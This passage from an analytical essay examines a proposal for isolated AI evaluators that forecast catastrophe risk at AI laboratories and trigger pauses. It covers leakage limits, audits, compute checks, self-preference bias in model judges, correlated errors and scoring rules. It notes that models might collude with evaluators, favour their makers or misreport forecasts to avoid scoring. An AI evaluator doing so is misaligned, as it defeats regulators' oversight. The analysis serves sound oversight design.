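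Isolation also stops the evaluator from searching the web. In the forecasting experiment in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026) avoided live searches by gathering evidence first and giving each model a fixed file. An operator could copy news and prediction-market prices into the isolated system every day. The operator should import the same broad feed for every laboratory, because a search for a specific pathogen would reveal what the evaluator had found.

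### What comes out and who holds the keys

Even a forecast that consists only of a probability can leak a little information. A probability given to the nearest tenth of a percentage point can take about 1,000 values, so it can carry roughly 10 bits. Fifty such forecasts a day could leak about 62 bytes, enough for a password but far too little for a laboratory's source code. If the operator allowed only 20 values, spaced closely at the low end, the daily maximum would fall to about 27 bytes.

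The sealed explanations could leak much more information, because they may run to pages and quote the records. Only a small clean team at the regulator should be able to decrypt them. The operator should be able to start and stop the evaluators but not copy the files, and the laboratory should not be able to cut off the feed. Both the operator and the regulator should have to approve any change to the software. The laboratory's engineers could inspect the output channels for leaks without seeing the evaluators' instructions.

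Abaluck wants to hide the choice of models from laboratories, but that will be difficult when only a handful of companies make suitable models and each knows whether it has supplied one. The operator could collect weights from all of them and keep secret which model it uses where, but a laboratory could still guess.

### How much access is possible now

Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels, which indicate how much confidence an audit deserves. In their January 2026 estimates, they describe the costs as very uncertain.

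| Level | What auditors get | Cost | What they could still miss | Expected readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Limited | Weeks or a few months of queries to a model, plus some internal documents | $300,000–$600,000 | Any deliberate concealment | Already possible |
| 2. Moderate | Months with samples of logs, computing records and staff interviews | $1m or more | Secret training runs and sophisticated fraud | Early to mid-2026 |
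| 3. High | Years of access to every model, process and decision | Several million dollars a year | Tampering with the monitoring system itself | Possibly early 2027 |
| 4. Very high | Continuous verification down to the chips, with surprise inspections | Several million dollars a year | Entirely new methods of evasion | Possibly late 2027 |

The dates for the top two levels assumed that large investments would begin soon. Abaluck's evaluators would read everything continuously, so they would need roughly the third level. Apollo's four months and Transluce's six weeks at OpenAI, with the limits described earlier, look more like the first two levels. A founder could begin forecasting from second-level samples, as long as every forecast carries a warning that the evaluator could not have seen a secret project.

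The third level also requires money from someone other than the laboratory, which is another reason to set up the common pool first.

### Checking that nothing is missing

A laboratory that wants to hide a training run can leave it out of the records, but the run still uses chips. Suppose the laboratory has 100,000 AI chips, which gives it 9 million chip-days in a 90-day quarter. If its records account for 8.1 million, the missing 900,000 would be enough for a hidden run on 10,000 chips lasting the whole quarter. Idle or broken chips might explain the gap, but the laboratory should have to prove it.

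Random sampling can then find smaller omissions. If 2% of experiments are missing from the evaluator's files, an auditor who looks for 150 experiments chosen at random has a 95% chance of finding at least one gap. The auditor must choose them from a list that the laboratory can't edit, such as the machines' own job logs. Otherwise the laboratory can delete an experiment from both the list and the files, and no sample will reveal the gap. Brundage and colleagues consider this kind of computing record technically difficult, and at their lower levels the auditor mostly has to trust what the laboratory says.

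They also want auditors to draw adverse conclusions when a company refuses access without good reason. For a forecaster, a refusal can be evidence of a dangerous project. Suppose a forecaster puts the chance of such a project at 1%, and laboratories with one refuse access 50% of the time while others refuse 10% of the time. A refusal should then raise the estimate to about 5%. The forecaster should not raise it further to punish the company, because any punishment should come from the regulator.

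### Making concealment a bad bet

The penalties Abaluck proposes for wilful concealment include large civil fines, suspension and prosecution. They would be heavier if the concealment foreseeably created a catastrophic risk to the public.

Fines alone are unlikely to be enough. If hiding a danger protects the illustrative $20bn gain from an early release, and the regulator discovers it one time in ten, the fine would have to reach $200bn to deter the laboratory. Suspension is a more credible threat. If a year's suspension cost the laboratory $100bn, concealment would stop being profitable once the chance of discovery passed 20%. Prosecution adds a personal threat to managers, who might otherwise let the company pay the penalty.

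Wilfulness is hard to prove, though, and a laboratory could deliberately keep poor records and blame carelessness. The law should therefore also impose a smaller penalty for incomplete records, regardless of intent.

Employees are often the best chance of discovering a secret training run. If ten people know about one and each has a 5% chance of reporting it, there is a 40% chance that at least one will. Raising each person's chance to 10% brings the total to 65%. These figures assume that the ten decide independently, but one dismissal can silence the other nine. A law should let employees contact the operator without telling their employer, protect them from dismissal for doing so, and override confidentiality agreements. Brundage and colleagues also suggest rewarding people who disclose computing power that a company hasn't accounted for.

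Models might also hide material or collude with evaluators, which is another reason to use evaluators of different origins and monitor every connection between them.

### Whether models go easy on their makers

The strongest models come from the companies under oversight, and an evaluator built on one of them might favour its maker, either because its training made it loyal or because it prefers text that resembles its own. Even without loyalty, that preference could affect a forecast, because laboratories use their own models for research and the evaluator may be reading notes written by a closely related model.

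Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, tested two models each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Chinese Qwen family, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. Each model answered 620 questions from doctors, then ranked all eight answers to each question without being told which model wrote which. To separate favouritism from quality, the researchers compared the rank each model gave its own answer with the average rank the other seven gave it. The models ranked their own answers 1.22 positions higher on average, and all eight showed the bias. Telling the models who wrote each answer reduced the bias by only 0.09 positions. The bias was about half as large in simulated consultations with patients.

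The same problem can extend to other models in the same family. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) collected 9,312 judgements from four families of older models whose weights anyone can download. Although no model judged its own text, answers received 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points more support from a judge in the same family than from judges in other families. Same-family text was easier for the judge to predict, and accounting for that shrank the effect by 61%, so familiarity probably explains a good part of it.

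*A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) re-examined an experiment in which five models chose between texts by people and by models. No model favoured its own maker's text, although the test had a 97% chance of detecting a 5-point preference. All five chose GPT-4's product descriptions 77% to 95% of the time, while people chose them 36%. The author sells measurements of how AI systems describe brands, and discloses that interest, but the data are public. If models do share a preference for model-written text, replacing a laboratory's own model with a rival's won't remove that bias.

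Tests of loyalty to a company are more reassuring. *Value Leakage* (2026) asked models for the probability that language models would lead to artificial general intelligence by 2035, and varied which company the question mentioned. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 gave the same probability when the question mentioned OpenAI, and Gemini 3.1 Pro gave a probability about 3.9% lower when it mentioned Google. *Corporate Loyalty* (2026) measured whether models play down their makers' controversies. On a scale from 0 (impartial) to 1 (totally partial to the maker), xAI's models scored 0.15.

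Anthropic also tested whether its models rated a transcript more favourably when told that Claude had written it. According to *Section 4b*, a summary of the results, the bias was under 0.2 points on a 10-point scale for Claude Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6. Models could still be lenient towards their own work, because telling them who wrote it may not trigger the bias. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) found that telling ten models who had taken an action made little difference to their ratings. But the models often rated an action as safer when it appeared as their own earlier turn in the conversation. In one setting, this made a model five times as likely to approve code that followed a malicious instruction.

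To avoid some of these biases with little effort, an operator should start each forecast in a new conversation, present the records as outside documents, and not tell the evaluator which model it is. In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025), older models gave higher ratings to the job candidate or software that matched their supposed identity in 20 of 24 tests, and telling a model it was a competitor could reverse its preference.

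The maker's own software can also lead a model to favor itself. *The Quiet Bundling* reports that Claude Opus 4.6, running inside Anthropic's coding tool, chose itself as judge 92% of the time even when the prompt recommended a competitor. Without the tool, the figure fell to 7%. The operator should run the model without the maker's software and never let an evaluator choose the rest of the panel.

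None of these experiments had a model forecast a disaster at its maker's laboratory from internal records. An operator could test for bias in such forecasts directly by giving every evaluator the same invented records under different company names. This would detect bias toward a company's name, but detecting bias toward familiar writing would require rewriting the records in another model's style.

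### When an evaluator should stand aside

The obvious rule that no evaluator should assess its own maker gives each laboratory a different panel. Suppose five equally dangerous laboratories each supply one evaluator. Four of the evaluators forecast 2% for every laboratory they assess, and the fifth forecasts 6%. The fifth evaluator's maker then receives an average forecast of 2%, while each of the other laboratories receives 3%. A trigger at 3% would stop those four laboratories but not the fifth evaluator's maker.

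Using the middle forecast instead of the average solves the problem in this example, because every laboratory then gets 2%. The operator should also keep collecting the excluded forecasts to look for favouritism. An evaluator that rates its maker safer than other laboratories may be right. Favouritism is more likely if it rates its maker safer than the other evaluators do but agrees with them about the other laboratories. Awuni and colleagues made a similar correction. The Qwen judge had looked strongly biased before the correction, largely because Qwen had written the best answers.

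### Five evaluators that count as two

Several evaluators protect against mistakes only if they make different ones. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, uses a standard formula for how many independent judges a panel is worth. If *n* judges' errors have an average correlation of *ρ*, the effective number is

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*).

Suppose five evaluators each have a 20% chance of missing a danger. In the last column below, all five make the same judgement in a share *ρ* of cases and judge independently in the rest.

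| Correlation of errors (*ρ*) | Effective number of evaluators | Typical error of their average, compared with one evaluator's | Chance that all five miss the danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0 | 45% | 0.03% |
| 0.2 | 2.8 | 60% | 4% |
| 0.39 | 2.0 | 72% | 8% |
| 0.77 | 1.2 | 90% | 15% |

Kohli measured a correlation of 0.39 among nine models from seven families that judged how pairs of sentences relate to each other. At that correlation, the nine models were equivalent to 2.18 independent judges, and adding more models could not raise that number above about 2.6. Together, the nine were right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model.

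The 0.77 correlation comes from *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026), which compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions with known outcomes. The paper cites correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters, but that range comes from another study, so the comparison is loose. The 0.77 also probably overstates the problem, because the paper measures error as the forecast minus the outcome, and every forecaster faces the same outcome. For example, two perfect forecasters would both give a fair coin a 50% chance of heads, so their errors would be identical on every toss.

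*How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) found that 32 models were worth about two votes when measured by right and wrong answers, but still only 4.2 to 6.5 on one alternative measure.

Building evaluators on models from different companies makes their errors somewhat less correlated. In *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of models that check product labels, errors had a correlation of 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families. At those correlations, five evaluators from one family would be equivalent to about 1.6 independent evaluators, and five from different families to about 2.1. Buying the best model from each company may reduce diversity. Kim, Garg and colleagues found in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) that when two models on one leaderboard both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared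 with 33% by chance. More accurate models agreed on their mistakes more often, even when they came from different companies.

Models also make similar forecasts. In *LLM-SoccerArena* (2026), seven models' forecasts for 104 football matches had an average correlation of 0.943. Averaging the forecasts gave a Brier score, a measure of squared error, only 0.0047 lower than the typical model's, which was above 0.5.

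### Choosing the panel

| Choice | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Leading closed models from several makers | Probably the best at reading complex records | Makers must hand over weights, and the models share many errors |
| Open-weight model that the operator trains further | The operator controls it and needs nobody's permission | Laboratories can practise on the public version |
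| Model that a government trains from scratch | No laboratory made it | Expensive, and likely to share other models' errors |
| Human panel with AI help | People's errors probably overlap less | Slow, and dependent on what the AI chooses to show them |

Open-weight models can be competitive with closed models at forecasting. Aitchison and colleagues, who work for the forecasting company Mantic, trained the open-weight gpt-oss-120b on past questions and compared it with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Kimi K2.5 on 113 public questions about events such as election candidacies. The five models scored within a few points of one another on a scale where always saying 50% scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100. The gap could be wider against newer closed models, or on a task that involves reading a laboratory's code.

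The experiment also shows that a forecaster unlike the others can improve a combined forecast. The best combination of five forecasts used two from the trained open model and one each from Gemini, GPT-5 and Grok. Removing Grok worsened the score by about 1.7 points, although Grok ranked only third on its own, while removing GPT-5 or Gemini worsened it by less than 0.1. The paper gives no margins of error, so the order matters more than the exact numbers.

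Building a forecaster on an open model doesn't necessarily make it independent of the laboratories, because some open models, such as OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, are made by them. A laboratory could also download the public version and rewrite its own records until the forecast risk fell. To make this harder, the operator should keep its further training of the model secret and change it regularly.

A government-trained model would have no commercial developer to be biased towards, but matching the most capable models would cost a great deal. It would probably also learn from much the same internet text as other models, which Spiro suggests is one reason models make the same errors. Training an open model further is a cheaper way to get a different model.

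Human forecasters can't read everything a laboratory produces, so an AI system would have to select and summarise material for them. If it left out a warning, the whole panel would miss it. To reduce this risk, some panel members should read a random sample of original records before seeing any summary or AI forecast. Spiro found no clear sign that forecasters on the website Metaculus had adopted language models' biases after ChatGPT appeared, but his test had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect as small as the one he estimated.

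A sensible first panel would have two closed models from different makers, one open model that the operator has trained further, and a small human group. Neither closed model should count towards the forecast for its own maker. The operator should add another evaluator only if its mistakes differ from those of the existing members, even if a more accurate candidate is available. Li and colleagues found that replacing at most two members of a panel could raise its effective size by 25% to 56% on one measure while slightly improving its accuracy. To choose this way, an operator needs a record of each evaluator's mistakes on resolved questions.

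## Scoring the forecasts and tying them to orders

A record of resolved forecasts is also how an operator can show a regulator that its evaluators are accurate enough to justify stopping a laboratory's work. The usual measure is the Brier score. Karger, Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *ForecastBench*, define it for a yes-or-no question as (*f* − *o*)², where *f* is the forecast probability and *o* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Here are three invented forecasts by one evaluator:

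| Question | Forecast | Outcome | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will the laboratory release its new model by 31 March? | 80% | Yes | 0.04 |
| Will the model score above 70% on a given benchmark? | 60% | No | 0.36 |
| Will the laboratory have a minor security incident in March? | 10% | No | 0.01 |

The evaluator's average score is 0.137. Lower is better, so this beats the 0.25 that a forecaster would score by always saying 50%, but three questions are too few to prove much.

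An evaluator gets its best (lowest) expected Brier score by reporting the probability it believes. If it believes the probability is *p* and reports *f*, its expected score is *p*(1 − *p*) + (*f* − *p*)². The first term depends only on how unpredictable the event is, and the second is smallest when *f* equals *p*. An evaluator that believes the probability is 70% therefore expects to score 0.21 if it reports 70%, and 0.25 if it exaggerates to 90%.

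Some questions are harder than others, so two forecasters being compared should answer the same ones. They also need to answer many questions. If the difference between their scores has a standard deviation of 0.15 from question to question, an operator needs about 350 questions for an 80% chance of confirming an average advantage of 0.02. At the 200 questions a year suggested earlier for comparing contractors, that would take 21 months.

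### How models compare with the best people

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, an ongoing test of AI forecasters on public questions. *How well can large language models predict the future?* reports an earlier round of results, in which the best model scored 0.101 and superforecasters scored 0.081 (lower is better). At the time, the institute projected that models would match superforecasters in late 2026.

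In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute announced in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that AI models had probably become as accurate as superforecasters. The leading system, from Cassi AI, searches for current evidence and combines several models. Its accuracy did not differ significantly from that of superforecasters (p = 0.41), and neither did the accuracy of entries from xAI and Google DeepMind (p between 0.14 and 0.16), but these results don't establish that the systems are equally accurate. The institute also last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, and it acknowledges that its method of extending the comparison to newer questions becomes less reliable over time.

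Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* adds that those superforecasters worked largely alone, although teams do better, and hardly updated their forecasts. Good Judgment has a financial interest because it sells superforecasting, but the criticism is fair. The institute planned a new human round for autumn 2026.

Competitions with fresh human forecasts support the same conclusion. In September an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by only 0.26 points per question, down from about 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. The latest gap is far too small to be significant, though four of the ten professionals individually beat every bot.

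On ordinary public questions, then, the best AI systems and the best people are roughly equal. But half of ForecastBench's questions come from prediction markets and similar platforms, and forecasters can see the current market price before they answer. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, a pseudonymous reanalysis, calculated how much that price is worth. The figures below use the Brier Index, on which always saying 50% scores 50 and perfect foresight scores 100:

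| Forecaster | Index on market questions |
|---|---|
| ForecastBench's baseline models, without the price | 51.5 |
| The same models, with the price | 68.1 |
| Anyone who simply copies the price | 70.9 |
| Superforecasters in 2024 | 75.6 |
| Cassi AI's system | 76.6 |

Dominus tested 527 forecasters and, after correcting for that number, found none clearly better than the price and 442 clearly worse. The superforecasters' score also depends on only 57 resolved market questions.

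An evaluator inside a laboratory would have no market price for most of its questions, because the public doesn't know enough to trade on them. Losing the price would probably hurt the best specialised systems less than it hurt the baseline models, which lack their search tools. Still, equal performance on public questions is a poor guide to performance on secret ones. Abaluck suggests that laboratories give employees money to trade on internal prediction markets. Those prices would help evaluators, but the employees trading would know that a high price could stop their own work.

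### Abaluck's own analysis

Abaluck analysed ForecastBench's data himself before the institute announced parity. For each round in 2025–26, he chose the model he expected to do best based on earlier rounds, to avoid crediting a model for one lucky round. These models beat the best ones from 2024 by more than chance would easily explain (p = 0.013). He judged them comparable to the median member of the public but worse than superforecasters.

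His finding that models improved is stronger than his finding about how they compare with people. His later data include no human forecasts, so he connected the two periods through two models that overlapped for six rounds. GPT-4.1 scored about 0.015 better than Claude 3.5 Sonnet on average, but in one round the gap differed from that average by 0.026. An error in this link would shift the models' position relative to people, but it would not undo the evidence that they had improved.

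The July results supersede his conclusion about superforecasters. Neither analysis tests whether a model that reads a laboratory's records will forecast better than good forecasters who can't see them, and his scheme depends on this being true.

### Why disasters can't provide the test

A trigger depends on small probabilities, and the Brier score hardly changes when a forecaster gets those wrong. If the true probability is 3% and an evaluator says 1%, its expected score worsens by 0.02², or 0.0004. The gap between the best model and superforecasters in the earlier ForecastBench results was fifty times larger.

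A more sensitive method is to collect all the forecasts of 1% and count how many of the events happened. Suppose the regulator wants an 80% chance of detecting a true rate of 3%, and accepts a 5% chance of wrongly accusing an evaluator whose 1% is correct. The usual approximation gives a requirement of about 240 independent resolved forecasts, and an exact calculation gives about 260. Of 240 forecast events, 2.4 should happen on average if the true rate is 1%, and 7.2 if it is 3%.

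If the events were disasters, the regulator would typically have to live through about seven of them to discover the mistake, and if the event were extinction, the first one would end the test. Five laboratories making one forecast a year each would need 48 years to produce 240 forecasts. Using several forecast horizons wouldn't speed this up much, because the horizons overlap.

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor imagine one forecaster who always knows the true probability and another who is identical except that he never forecasts below 1%. If the events' true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 100%, it would take about a trillion forecasts to tell reliably from their Brier scores which forecaster is better. They conclude that nobody can detect a forecaster who systematically overestimates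 very rare events.

A regulator can catch an evaluator who exaggerates the chance of rare events by looking at the low forecasts separately instead of averaging them with everything else. If an evaluator gives 1% to each of 300 independent events whose true chance is one in a million, almost certainly none will happen. If 1% were correct, there would be a 95% chance of at least one. This check needs hundreds of comparable events, though, and there will never be that many catastrophes to forecast.

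### Testing evaluators on frequent events

Abaluck proposes testing evaluators on events that happen more often. Besides release dates and benchmark scores, he suggests company valuations after a release, performance on laboratory troubleshooting tasks in biology, and how often a model can persuade people to do something costly, such as buying a product. The operator would compare the evaluators' answers with those of superforecasters and prediction markets.

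Forecasting release dates and benchmark scores is a good test of whether an evaluator understands the records. An evaluator that can't predict next month's benchmark score should not decide whether to pause the industry. However, most of these questions have middling probabilities, so they don't show whether the evaluator can tell 1% from 3%. The operator should add many questions about unlikely events. Forecasting ten kinds of minor security failure every month at five laboratories would produce 600 forecasts a year. If the failures were independent, the operator would have the 240 forecasts it needs in about five months.

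The 240 forecasts probably wouldn't be fully independent, because one flaw in widely used software can affect all five laboratories in the same month. By the formula for correlated judges given earlier, a correlation of just 0.05 would make them equivalent to about 19 independent forecasts.

Scoring an evaluator on frequent events also doesn't test its forecasts of the last steps before a disaster. Suppose it correctly gives an 80% chance that a new model will be able to help with a biological weapon, but doesn't know whether the chance that someone then uses the model successfully is 0.1% or 5%. Its forecast of an attack could be anywhere from 0.08% to 4%, and scoring it on the proxy events would test only the 80% estimate.

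In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament with 169 superforecasters and specialists in subjects such as AI and pandemics, who disagreed widely about the risk of extinction. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* later scored them on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. The two groups were about equally accurate overall, so their records didn't show which group to believe about extinction.

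AI progress is particularly hard to forecast. Astral Codex Ten reports that top human and AI forecasters have underestimated it every year. In summer 2026, for example, they gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous math problems, by the end of the year. Some experts regard these misses as one large error repeated across related questions. Either way, an evaluator with an excellent record on elections or security incidents may still be late to predict recursive self-improvement.

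### How far apart the extinction estimates are

In the 2022 tournament, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. According to Narayanan and Kapoor, a quarter of the AI experts gave 12% or higher and a quarter gave 0.25% or lower. A quarter of the superforecasters gave 1% or higher and a quarter gave close to zero. *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the median estimates of extinction from any cause were 6% for experts and 1% for superforecasters. The participants had months to argue and could earn money for persuading others, but few changed their minds.

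Either group could be biased. Readers of the announcement pointed out that 42% of the experts and 9% of the superforecasters had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which takes extinction risks seriously, and that 51% of the experts dropped out. The wording of the question may also affect the estimates. When the institute asked members of the public for odds (such as 1 in 1,000) instead of percentages, their estimates of extinction risk were about a million times lower. One of its employees thought the effect would be smaller for experts and superforecasters, who are more used to such questions.

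The institute's 2026 survey asked about AI catastrophes that kill more than 10% of people within five years, a broader category than extinction. In *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert put the chance of such a catastrophe by 2100 at 2% if AI progresses slowly up to 2030 and 10% if it progresses rapidly. The chances by 2030 were 0.08% and 1%. These short-term figures are closer to what a regulator needs, but they depend heavily on how fast AI improves, which forecasters have so far predicted badly.

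The experts and superforecasters disagree by enough to change decisions. Spread evenly from 2022 to 2100, the experts' 3% extinction risk is about 0.04% a year and the superforecasters' 0.38% is about 0.005%. In the earlier illustration, society should stop an early release if it adds more than 0.011% to the risk of extinction. If one release carried a whole year's risk, society should stop it under the experts' estimate but not under the superforecasters'.

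### Whether such numbers can justify an order

Narayanan and Kapoor think that governments should not restrict AI based on these estimates. A forecaster can normally justify a probability with past cases, as a car insurer does, or with a well-tested theory, as astronomers do for asteroid impacts. Human extinction from AI has neither, so forecasters must rely on their own judgement, which nobody can check against a record of similar events. Such a forecast therefore fails their test, mentioned earlier, that a policymaker must be able to explain it to the public.

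They also suspect that the estimates are too high. People who worry about AI are more likely to work on the subject or take up forecasting it. Some scoring rules may add to the problem. The logarithmic score, which the forecasting website Metaculus uses, gives an infinite penalty to anyone who assigns 0% to something that then happens, so an unsure forecaster has a reason to guess high. Saying 0.01% when the truth is 1% adds about four times as much to the expected penalty as saying 1% when the truth is 0.01%. The Brier score penalises these two errors equally, but only slightly.

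One reader replied that uncertainty also weakens the case against restrictions. If nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to be confident that restrictions are unnecessary, or that Narayanan and Kapoor are also right that restrictions would increase the risk. A regulator that refuses to write down a number still has to judge the risk, because allowing a release assumes that the risk is low enough.

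Another reader supported the essay by arguing that companies always do some safety work to make their products usable, so a scenario "without safety measures" is not clearly defined. Abaluck's questions partly avoid this problem by naming a particular release and its safeguards. His evaluators would also have evidence that the tournament's participants lacked. For example, a log of repeated failures to contain a model would help them forecast the next three months, even if it were little help in forecasting 2100.

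Narayanan and Kapoor accept forecasts of AI milestones and economic effects, where forecasters can build a track record. They would probably object much less to Abaluck's dashboard than to his automatic pause. Their argument is strongest against a long, industry-wide halt based only on an estimate of extinction risk. It is weaker against a short halt at one laboratory to examine what worried the evaluator, because the audit can produce the explanation the forecast lacks.

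### Turning several forecasts into one trigger

A regulator also needs a rule for combining risks. Suppose an evaluator gives 2%, 3% and 4% to three different disasters, and the trigger is 5%. Taking the largest, as Abaluck suggests, gives 4% and no pause. The chance that at least one happens depends on how the disasters are related:

| Relationship between the three disasters | Chance of at least one | Above the 5% trigger? |
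|---|---|---|
| The less likely ones happen only if the most likely one does | 4% | No |
| Independent | 8.7% | Yes |
| No two can happen together | 9% | Yes |

If three events with forecast probabilities of 2%, 3% and 4% are independent, the chance of avoiding all three is 0.98 × 0.97 × 0.96, or 91.3%, so the chance that at least one happens is 8.7%. The same forecasts therefore lead to opposite orders under two reasonable rules.

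Using the largest risk also makes the result depend on who writes the questions. A 6% risk of a biological attack would stop work, but the same risk split into 3% from viruses and 3% from bacteria would not. Similarly, if five laboratories each add an independent 1.2% risk, each is well below the trigger, though together they create a 5.9% risk.

The most likely disaster is also not always the worst. With the values used earlier, a 4% risk of the $10tn epidemic has an expected cost of $400bn and a 0.01% risk of extinction has an expected cost of $800bn, yet the largest-probability rule would direct attention to the epidemic. A regulator should set a separate trigger for each kind of disaster, based on the harm it would do, and another for the chance of at least one disaster across all laboratories.

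Frequent forecasts create false alarms too. If each day's forecast had an independent 1% chance of crossing the trigger by mistake, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year would be 97%. After a crossing, the operator should rerun the evaluators and, unless the forecast is far above the trigger, wait a few days to see whether it stays above the trigger.

### Where to set the level

Abaluck doesn't specify a trigger level, apart from his extreme case of a 10% risk of extinction within a year. Koh and Sanguanmoo, whose speed limit he cites, don't give a number either, but their model shows how a regulator could derive one. In their model, the best limit follows the path the regulator would choose if it controlled the technology itself, so the regulator should set the limit by weighing benefits against harms. The limit also changes as the regulator learns, so a trigger fixed at 5% for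 ten years would be a crude substitute.

In their model, there is also a reason to pause even when the expected harm is smaller than the benefit, because scaling up is irreversible and waiting keeps open the option of stopping if bad news arrives. Suppose a new AI model has a 1 in 20 chance of carrying a 0.1% risk of extinction, and otherwise carries none. The average risk is 0.005%, below the 0.011% limit. With the earlier values, releasing it now brings $900bn in benefits and $400bn in expected harm, a net gain of $500bn.

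Suppose a one-month audit would reveal which case is true, at a cost of $50bn in lost benefits. The regulator would then release the model 19 times out of 20, for an expected gain of $855bn, or $805bn after subtracting the cost of the audit. That is $305bn more than the expected gain from releasing the model without the audit, which the forecast alone would have allowed. An audit that could reveal nothing would lose $50bn for no benefit.

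Koh and Sanguanmoo add that waiting can give people time to make a dangerous technology safer, and that their result still holds if making it safer is harder once the technology operates on a large scale. A trigger should therefore account for what the auditors could learn and the engineers could fix during a pause. Their model does not cover who should make those judgements.

### Forecasts that nobody can score

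If an evaluator gives a 6% chance of disaster should a laboratory release a model, and the regulator stops the release, nobody will ever learn whether 6% was right. The absence of a disaster is not evidence either way, because the forecast was about a release that didn't happen. An evaluator could therefore exaggerate every serious risk indefinitely without being found out, because the regulator would block the releases that would have tested its forecasts.

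The operator also has to decide how an unscored forecast affects the evaluator's record, and both obvious rules give the evaluator a reason to misreport. Suppose a forecast of 5% triggers a pause, and the evaluator believes the risk is 4%. If it reports 4%, its expected Brier penalty is 0.038. If unscored forecasts carry no penalty, it can avoid this by reporting 6%, which causes a pause and leaves the forecast unscored. If the operator instead gives credit for each forecast that resolves, the evaluator has a reason to report less than 5% even when it believes the risk is 6%. Training an AI evaluator on past scores could teach it the same habits, even though it doesn't want money.

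Economists and computer scientists have studied this problem in decision markets, where forecasters predict the result of each available action and someone uses the predictions to choose one. *General Truthfulness Characterizations Via Convex Analysis* (2012) explains that an ordinary scoring rule fails because only the chosen action produces an outcome.

For example, a regulator might approve whichever of two safety plans has the lower forecast risk, and pay an evaluator for improving on an earlier forecast for the approved plan. Everyone agrees that plan A carries a 4% risk. The earlier forecast for plan B is 3%, but the evaluator believes the risk is 10%. If the evaluator reports 10%, the regulator chooses A, and the evaluator earns nothing because it can't improve on a forecast it already agrees with. If the evaluator reports 3.9%, the regulator chooses B, the plan the evaluator thinks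 is more dangerous, and the evaluator expects to be paid because its expected Brier score is about 0.0012 better than the earlier forecast's.

Yiling Chen and co-authors proved in 2011 that such a market strictly rewards honesty if and only if the decision is random and every action has some chance of selection, according to *Eliciting Social Knowledge for Creditworthiness Assessment* (2021). *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021) points out that the regulator can still choose the better action most of the time. If it picks plan B only 10% of the time, it can multiply B's score by ten when it does. The evaluator's expected reward is then the same as if both plans had been carried out and scored, so it gains nothing by lying about B.

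No regulator could responsibly do this with disasters. Releasing a model 1% of the time despite a 6% forecast of the $10tn epidemic would cost an expected $6bn per decision. With a 6% forecast of extinction, the expected cost would be $4.8tn.

*Eliciting Social Knowledge for Creditworthiness Assessment* found a partial solution. Under certain assumptions, a fixed rule can reward honesty if forecasters report at the same time without seeing one another's answers. Each is then unsure which decision will follow from its report. An operator should therefore collect its evaluators' forecasts at the same time and keep them sealed until all are in. This improves the incentives but doesn't supply the missing outcomes.

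When two options are both acceptable, such as two good monitoring systems a laboratory could use next month, a regulator can also choose between them at random and score the forecasts for each. Astral Codex Ten describes another test, in which the Forecasting Research Institute uses the strategy game Freeciv because researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what would have happened.

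Asking for a second forecast may be the most useful measure in a real pause. An evaluator whose forecast passes the trigger should also state the probability that the audit will find particular problems, such as a safeguard that testers can defeat within a day. The audit will settle those questions even if nobody releases the model.

### Who takes the blame for a mistake

Even a well-designed score may matter less to an operator than the blame it would face for a mistake. Let *p* be the probability of a disaster, *A* the blame for a false alarm and *M* the blame for missing a disaster. An operator that cares only about blame will sound the alarm when *pM* is greater than (1 − *p*)*A*, that is, when *p* is above *A*/(*A* + *M*). If *M* is 50 times *A*, the operator will act at about 2%. If *M* is only ten times *A*, it will wait until about 9%. An operator that sets its threshold this way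 takes no account of what would be best for society.

The likely biases in the table below are inferences from each operator's position, not measured effects:

| Operator | Cost of a false alarm | Cost of a missed disaster | Likely bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory | Its own lost sales | Damages up to what it owns | Too low |
| Government agency | Complaints from industry and ministers | Public inquiry and dismissals | Too high, unless political leaders are hostile to warnings |
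| Government contractor | An annoyed client | Loss of the contract and its reputation | Towards what the client wants |
| Licensed verifier that the laboratory chooses | Loss of a paying customer | Possible loss of its licence | Too low |
| Invited assessor | Loss of access | Damage to its reputation | Too low, though staff who fear AI may lean the other way |

A missed disaster is obvious afterwards, but a false alarm is hard to prove because the pause it led to may have prevented the harm. Fear of blame should therefore make an agency with secure funding too cautious. It may only make the agency stricter about survivable accidents, though, because nobody would be left to blame it for extinction, the risk that matters most to Abaluck.

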